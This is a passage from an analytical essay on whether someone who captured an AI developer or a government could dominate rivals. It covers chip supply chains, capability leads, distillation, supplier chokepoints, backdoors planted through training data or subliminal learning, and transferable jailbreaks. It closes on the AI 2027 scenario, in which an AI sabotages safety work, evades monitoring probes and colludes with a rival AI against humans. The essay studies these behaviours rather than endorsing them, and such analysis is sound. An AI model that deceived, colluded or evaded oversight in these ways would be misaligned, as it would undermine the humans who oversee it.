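How many rivals a captor would still have depends on what they capture. Someone who captured Anthropic would still face OpenAI and Google, whose models are nearly as good, or better at some tasks, as well as the Chinese developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers and argues that each is strong enough to change the economics of AI. DeepSeek, for example, was little known before its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025.

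Someone who captured the American government could try to take all three leading American AI developers at once. China's dozens of developers offer less protection against capture of the state than their number suggests because, as Segal notes, the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology companies. Counting by state rather than by developer, only two states have AI at or near the frontier.

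### The chip supply chain

The developers in turn depend on a few chip suppliers. These are the main ones:

| What they supply | Leading firms | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia | United States |
| Finished processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

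Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and Google's own AI chips, and only ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs for the smallest features. Someone trying to control the supply of AI chips would therefore have few targets, but they lie under several governments, and no single capture would give control of the whole supply chain. Someone who seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan would soon need ASML's spare parts and engineers. Seizing the American government would give control of Nvidia and a TSMC factory in Arizona, but most of TSMC's advanced production would still be in Taiwan.

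Whoever controls one link in the chip supply chain can stop everyone's supply. Existing chips keep working for years, so a halt in production would leave each country with roughly the computing power it already had. Someone who held the United States would start with most of the world's computing power. If they only needed to keep others from catching up, interrupting the chain could be more useful than owning it.

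The governments along the supply chain also influence one another. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, partly because of American pressure. Whoever covertly captured the American government would inherit this influence. An open coup might instead lead the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to withhold machines, processors and memory from the captor.

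Epoch AI's research found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. But Stewart also describes trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded export controls by moving $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A captor who relied on export controls to hold rivals back would need to enforce them much better than the United States has.

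### How long the lead is

Leads among the American companies are short. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic held this lead for only about a week before GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

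A gap of a few points may not mean much. In another Epoch publication, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure Epoch used in November. Epoch's 90% ranges for leading models from the summer of 2026 are also about four to six points wide. A single score also doesn't show differences between skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A captor would need a lead in whatever skills a takeover required.

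Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, which means their developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone can download and run the model. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models from any country lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months.

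The newest measurement is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, it counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched that model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (United States) | 2024 | 71 days |
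| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 2026 | 175 days |

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, it had reached 93 days by December 3. The lag also measures only past progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and nobody yet knows how long open models will take to close that 31-point gap.

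The choice of index can greatly change the measured lag. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's o1 reached DeepSeek-R1's level only 34 days before DeepSeek released R1, not 130. For Kimi K3, Epoch's scores imply a longer lag instead, with an American model reaching its level 133 days before Moonshot announced it. Given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's own score, that lag could be anywhere from under three months to just over seven.

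Tests that a developer picks are even less reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. That would suggest no lag, but Epoch scored Kimi K3 about four points lower.

Small percentage gaps can also mislead. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's 2026 index found a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, and describes this as near parity. But the 3% rise from 169 to 174 on Epoch's index represents about four months of progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to measure all models with a single set of benchmarks. For instance, once most models score close to full marks on a test, their scores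 can no longer show how far apart they are.

The gap may hardly matter for much everyday work. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for a takeover. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

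All these figures describe models that the public can use. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful unreleased models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Chinese developers may be holding models back too, but if the American companies are holding back more, the published gaps are smaller than the gap between the best models each side has. That larger gap is the relevant one here, because someone who captured a laboratory from the inside would get its unreleased models.

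Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is one organisation's assessment of its own kind of work, but it suggests that someone who seized a government in late 2026 and tried to replace its staff with the leading public models would have had trouble keeping the government running.

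### Distillation as a cause of catching up

Followers can close a gap by *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, only an account or a way around the restrictions on accounts. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

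In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

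Reuters did not name these sources, and each side has an interest in its own account. American officials can make a stronger case for restrictions if copying explains China's progress, while Chinese companies look more capable if it doesn't. Some Western companies also worry that policymakers will overreact. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a letter in which industry signatories ask policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction of models.

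How much followers depend on distillation matters because it works only while the leader lets others use its models. If distillation is the main way they catch up, a captor could slow every follower by closing the leading models to customers, and the lags measured in 2026 would understate later ones. If followers rely mostly on their own research, they would keep advancing. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may already be providing a partial test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that these pressures may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from fewer chips and how much from less distillation.

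A captor could not take back models that others had already downloaded. Any government with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and enough chips can keep running it, whatever happens to Moonshot or the American companies. That gives the other centres a fallback a few months behind the public frontier. The fallback would be less independent if distillation could pass a model's hidden traits to other models.

### Whether a small lead could be decisive

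Even a reliable figure for the lead would not show whether it was enough for world domination. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a small lead probably would not be. In their example, AI advances through numbered capability levels. People who want their country to win the race seem to assume that some level gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level below. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

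They support this with Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI advances are unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could get fifteen levels ahead. Adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder for the leader to advance than for followers to catch up. Rivals can also distil the leader's models, sabotage its projects or steal its model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which a company at the top level could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies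 at the second or third level. A thief with the skill and chips to use a stolen model could close even a large gap at once.

The levels have no units, so it is unclear whether a six-month gap is one level or fifteen. The answer depends on how fast AI is improving. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the same gap could go from a minor handicap to a decisive one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this possibility and reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI altogether, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't help the polycentric objection, which must also account for AI captors. If the leading AI escaped its developers during rapid progress, it would take the lead with it.

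### A test in which a small step made a large difference

A December 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, challenges the continuity argument. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any flaws for them to find, and both models did original security research to get in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

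By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was only four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's general index, or between three and four months of progress at the recent rate. Yet Astra always succeeded at this task, while Sol never did.

Steady improvement in AI can produce such a jump when many steps all have to go right, as in a disarming nuclear strike. If, for example, an attack has 50 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99% it will succeed in about 60% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 95%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the true figures would differ, but small gains in reliability can still make an attack that almost always fails succeed most of the time.

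This weakens the continuity argument without refuting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are concerned with world domination, which would take many more abilities than breaking into one network, and a decisive lead in one ability may be useless for another. Such a lead may also be brief. If the lag that Mantell and Stewart report persists, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability about half a year after its release. Until then, potential victims that are OpenAI customers can use GPT-6 Astra to look for their own weaknesses, though they could not do this with a model that a captor kept secret.

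The network had no active defenders to watch for intruders, disconnect machines or change passwords. The result therefore shows that these models can find a way through a well-protected network and exploit it, but not that they could do so unnoticed or keep control once the owners began to respond. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, which may have made the attack easier. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which makes the test more relevant to a capture, because whoever controlled the developer could do the same.

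The price may matter as much as the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so a thousand similar attempts would cost about $168,000. A captor could afford to attack companies and ministries in many countries on the same day, before any of them could warn the rest. Each defender would have to detect the intrusion separately, and those without access to the newest models would have to use older ones. A test closer to this situation would give a team of defenders a model six months older than the attacker's and measure how often they detected the intruder and regained control.

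## Failures and cut-offs that spread through shared suppliers

An attacker who breaks into ministries one at a time has to succeed at each of them, even if each attempt takes little effort. Someone who controls one of their suppliers may not have to, because customers let a supplier's updates, cloud services and AI models into their systems every day. Formally independent governments often use the same products, so whoever captured the company behind a product might gain a way into every government that uses it.

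How much this matters depends on what the captor can do after compromising a supplier. In the earlier example of five governments with one supplier, compromising the supplier gave the captor command of all five. In practice, the captor might only be able to switch off their systems or read their secrets. Past incidents have often involved disruption or spying, but very rarely command.

### How governments use the hubs of a network

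*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can deliberately exploit such dependence. Money, goods and information cross borders through networks, and large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

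A state needs laws and agencies that let it give a hub orders, as well as authority over the hub. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT and cut countries off from it, so long as they agreed. With internet communications, the United States could make its companies hand over information without asking any ally, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another state be cut off from the network.

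The need for allies to agree may be a weak protection against someone who captured only the American government. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on the European Union's orders, but in 2018 it disconnected several of them again under the threat of American sanctions that the European Union opposed.

Other scholars think dependence usually runs both ways. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided relationships tend to even out as others fill the gaps. Nye added that states with entangled economies have less reason to attack one another, because an attack would also hurt the attacker. That prospect would restrain a government that answers to its businesses and voters, but perhaps not a usurper or a misaligned AI that could accept the losses.

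### Three incidents

No captor has yet used a supplier to take over several governments, so the closest evidence comes from one spying operation and two accidents.

| Incident | How far it spread | Time to notice and recover |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 customers installed a corrupted update; hackers exploited about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies | About nine months to notice; an estimated 12 to 18 months for the government to recover fully |
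| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | Minutes to notice; about 97% working again within six days |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Users in more than 60 countries reported trouble with over 3,500 companies' services | Minutes to notice; about 15 hours to recover |

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Hackers whom the American government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the company and hid a back door in Orion updates it sent out between March and June 2020. They used the back door against only about 0.6% of the customers who had installed those updates. Their victims included the Treasury and the Justice Department, where they read email. In some networks they could also create false credentials and act as administrators, so they could have altered or destroyed data. There is no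 public evidence that they tried to steer any agency's actions.

The SolarWinds attackers probably chose so few targets because each intrusion took skilled people's time and increased the risk of discovery. AI agents could remove the shortage of labour, but more intrusions would still mean more chances for someone to notice. Suppose each victim has an independent 1% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is about 67% with 109 victims, and detection is practically certain with 18,000. A single victim who notices can then warn everyone else who uses the product. The security company FireEye found the SolarWinds operation after someone registered an extra phone to an employee's account. Within days of FireEye's announcement, governments and companies around the world were looking for the same back door.

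The assumption that victims detect intruders independently favours the defenders. If they all use the same security product, a captor who evaded it could go undetected by all of them at once.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some American emergency phone lines stopped working. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of all Windows computers had crashed, but the damage was great because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks.

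The Amazon failure began in northern Virginia, where two automated programs interfered with each other and left a database service without a working internet address. Other Amazon services failed because they depended on that database. The outage also affected Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website in Britain.

Both accidents disrupted systems without giving anyone secrets or the power to issue orders, and everyone knew about them immediately, whereas a covert captor would want to stay hidden. A deliberate outage could still help a captor who needed to keep other governments from coordinating for a few hours or days. CrowdStrike's mistake also shows how quickly a trusted update can reach millions of machines, with enough access to stop them from running. Someone who controlled that channel could have sent working malicious code instead of a broken file. This would be much closer to control,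 but the captor would then have had to use the access on thousands of different networks without any of their owners noticing.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

An AI supplier's product may be the best available defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

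Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

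Governments did not get equal access to Claude Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early. Germany's cybersecurity agency learned how it worked in talks with Anthropic but could not run tests, The Decoder reported. *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the European Union still had no access in May, although the Pentagon and major American banks did.

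Exclusion mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic told the software's maintainers about the flaws. When they repaired OpenBSD and Linux, German ministries could install the repairs as easily as American banks could. A captor would have kept the flaws secret. Widely used software would then be a shared supplier, because an unreported flaw in Linux exists in every country that runs it, and the captor could exploit it without taking over any company.

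### The export order of June 2026

In early June, Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. On June 12, the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

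The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the one demonstration it reviewed turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with President Trump's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users.

The order applied equally to US allies Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic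 to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again at the end of the month, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Allied politicians reacted strongly to the cut-off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said "It is never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. It also reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory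 body, saw the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal in its *Dependence Day?* (2026).

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed with the many Europeans who called the order a "kill switch". He thought the government had not deliberately aimed it at Europe or any other ally, which fits fairly well with the fact that American customers lost the models too. But the government's motive matters little for judging what a captor could do. Officials gave the order on a Friday evening, and the company obeyed at once. In 2019 Farrell and Newman had found no American institution able to cut other states out of internet communications, but export controls let the government cut off access to AI models.

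Someone who captured the American government could presumably send the same order to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could not have cut anyone off from those companies' models, but it could have withdrawn its own without any order. Segal expects that AI companies might withdraw their models from weaker states in disputes over taxes or regulation.

The direct harm in June was small, because most users had had Fable 5 for only a few days and could go back to an older model. Losing a model would do more harm to a hospital or an army that had reorganised its work around it over several years. Some institutions are already starting to depend on models in this way. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

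### Slower losses of access

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access than Fable 5's users. Constantin describes it as cut off by the June order, but MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that, according to a European Commission statement on July 1, Anthropic's offer of access had not yet led to access. ENISA therefore lost the access it had been offered rather than a service it was already using. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the Commission had to raise the matter with the White House as well as with Anthropic.

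ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 on September 10, but it did not have the successor, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. Britain's access had also worsened. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations could test it. This was apparently the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before, so this one refusal may not reflect a general policy.

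These delays affect whether other governments would notice a capture. A government that wants to check a foreign model for hidden loyalties needs access to it, which for closed American models depends on the company's goodwill and the US government's consent. A captor could refuse access, citing the same commercial or security reasons that honest developers give, so a refusal would be little evidence of capture.

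Similar cases have occurred with ordinary software. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi and had its services back in about a week. Suppliers that operate in many countries have to consider the demands of many governments, which may limit how far any one government, captured or not, can use a supplier against the others.

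### Whether a hidden flaw could pass between rival models

If a captor corrupted one developer's model, governments could turn to a rival's model unless it had the same flaw. Developers often train models on other models' answers, and a 2025 experiment showed that this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the answers.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

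In a second, more worrying version, the researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They again collected only numbers from it, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

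The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the model before such extra training. A teacher built on one of OpenAI's small models did not pass its favourite animal to a student built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Traits could pass between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, apparently because both started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let J be the matrix that records how a model's outputs on some set of prompts change when its weights change slightly. If the teacher has moved away from the shared starting point by a small amount d, its outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by an amount proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is then proportional to

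dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even numbers, therefore tends to pull the student in the direction the teacher has already gone, and never the opposite way. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument no longer holds.

Later work has made the effect look more fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Google's Gemma, but found that small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. If that is right, a developer who trained all the weights might not inherit the trait. However, the researchers worked on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its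 training service works. The original experiment had found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models.

American and Chinese developers generally train their own base models, so a Chinese model distilled from Claude would probably not pick up a hidden loyalty through subliminal learning, which depends on the two models sharing a base model. Models are more likely to share one inside a single company, or among the many businesses and ministries that adapt the same open-weight model. For those businesses and ministries, subliminal learning hardly matters, since every copy would already contain any flaw in the base model.

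Flaws can also spread without distillation. Researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Developers all collect text from the public internet, so several could pick up the same documents. The trigger in that study only made the models produce gibberish, and planting a lasting loyalty would be much harder.

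Rival models can also share weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of text that defeat safety training, then tried them on closed ones. The best version worked about 88% of the time on GPT-3.5, about 54% on GPT-4, and only 2% on Claude 2. Those models are long obsolete, but the results show that an attack can work on different companies' models even when they share no supplier. A company that trains its models differently may escape most of it.

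### How far countries have separated their technology

China is the main exception to dependence on American suppliers. The CrowdStrike failure barely affected it, because few Chinese organisations used the product. Chinese companies also run their own clouds and train their own AI. The separation is incomplete, since most Chinese desktop computers still run Windows and, according to the research firm IDC, Chinese companies supplied only about two fifths of the AI accelerator chips sold in the country in 2025. But neither dependence would let an American captor switch off China's existing AI models, so at least one major centre of power would keep working through a cut-off like the one in June 2026.

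Europe is in a much weaker position. Nolan reports that over four fifths of the technology the European Union uses comes from outside the bloc, as does 70% of its cloud computing. Synergy Research, a market analysis firm, found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022 and then stopped falling. Mistral, in France, is the closest the European Union has to a frontier developer, but its models lag behind American ones.

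Some public bodies have begun to replace American products. By the end of 2025, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved nearly 80% of its office computers, excluding those in the tax administration, from Microsoft's office software to a free alternative. The International Criminal Court decided to make a similar change, and the European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with a French one. But word processors and search engines are relatively easy to replace, and none of these changes would give a European government its own frontier AI model.

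On June 3, 2026, nine days before the export order, the European Commission proposed a larger programme. The Commission hopes for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but has not confirmed where the money will come from. It wants to triple data center capacity within five to seven years. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

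A government that loses access to an AI model may regain the lost ability sooner by waiting for other companies to match the model than by building its own. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Waiting helps a government that can tolerate being a year behind, but not one facing a captor who already has the next model.

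A captor who used a chokepoint openly would also weaken it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. French and German intelligence agencies were working with European suppliers within a week of the order, according to The News International. A patient captor would therefore have good reason to keep every service running and use it for spying or quiet influence until a cut-off could be decisive.

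Buying from several suppliers is quicker than building a national industry. In a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% used five or more AI models, up from 29% a year earlier. The European Union had a second supplier to turn to in May 2026, when OpenAI offered it a cybersecurity model while Anthropic's remained unavailable. But both companies are under the US government's authority, so using both protects a customer if one company is captured, but not if the government is. Different suppliers can also provide the same model, as when participants in Project Glasswing could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself.

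Extra suppliers can make spying easier. Suppose a ministry uses three AI suppliers and a captor has a 10% chance of compromising each, independently of the others. The chance that the ministry loses all three is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is leaking its secrets is about 27%. The risk of losing control is also about 27% if any one model can act alone, but it falls to 2.8% if two must agree before acting.

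## Scenarios, exercises and studies of emergency response

Requiring two AI models to agree before either can act protects a ministry only if the models don't conspire against it. They do conspire in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Its "race" ending, one of two, is among the most detailed accounts of how a misaligned AI could get from one laboratory to control of the world.

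Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote each period of their scenario by asking what would happen next. This method can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely, since every added detail could turn out differently. They explored many other branches and say they are not particularly attached to this one.

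### From one laboratory to two governments

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a human. Its training rewarded success more reliably than honesty, and Agent-4 has developed its own goals. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from the data center, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

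OpenBrain catches Agent-4. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that read its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and no single piece of evidence is conclusive. A whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, only two months behind. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away.

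The capture becomes truly covert only after this. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gains trust by being useful. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. The scenario deliberately does not assume that it could talk any person into anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying extremely well, and breaks the rules only when it is almost certain not to be caught. The scenario describes December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

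In early 2028 DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each AI warns its own government about the other country's new weapons, so both armed forces give their AI more control, and both countries build zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the governments agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. It is meant to serve everyone, but the two AIs have designed it to serve their own interests. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

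### Where others could have intervened

Other centres of power have many chances to stop this, including several before Agent-4 exists.

| Date in the story | Who could intervene | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Britain's AI institute | OpenBrain promised to share models before deployment, but counts only external deployment |
| July 2027 | Rival American companies | They ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, which already has the president's support |
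| August 2027 | China | It wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere |
| October 2027 | The US Congress | It issues subpoenas but does not stop the work |
| October 2027 | European countries, India, Israel, Russia and China | They demand a pause but do not enforce one |
| November 2027 | China | It offers unprecedented concessions, which the president refuses because the United States is winning |
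| 2028 | DeepCent's AI | It understands the danger but makes a deal with Agent-5 |
| 2029 | International monitors | They watch the old AI being replaced, but the new one's goals are a sham |

In Kokotajlo et al.'s scenario "AI 2027", intelligence agencies fear that a rogue AI might escape and seek a foreign government's protection. American officials agree in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centers, but nobody uses it in the scenario's race ending.

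Judged by the four premises of the polycentric objection, the other centres are still independent in October 2027 and have noticed that something is wrong, but they are unwilling to go beyond demands. China has nuclear weapons and a strong reason to sabotage OpenBrain, yet it only asks for a treaty. The scenario's own summary recognises that China might do more, since it predicts that such a race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". This part of the story is weak evidence against the objection because it assumes restraint, and strategists disagree about whether states would show it. The account of 2028 is a more serious challenge, because by then the governments rely on AI to tell them whether AI is dangerous and so have lost their independence without being invaded.

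In the other ending, the same vote goes the other way. Two members changing their minds would have reversed the 6–4 result. The United States then merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI whose reasoning people can monitor. No foreign government comes to the rescue in either ending, and the outcome depends on a decision by ten people in one country.

### Whether everyone else would stand still

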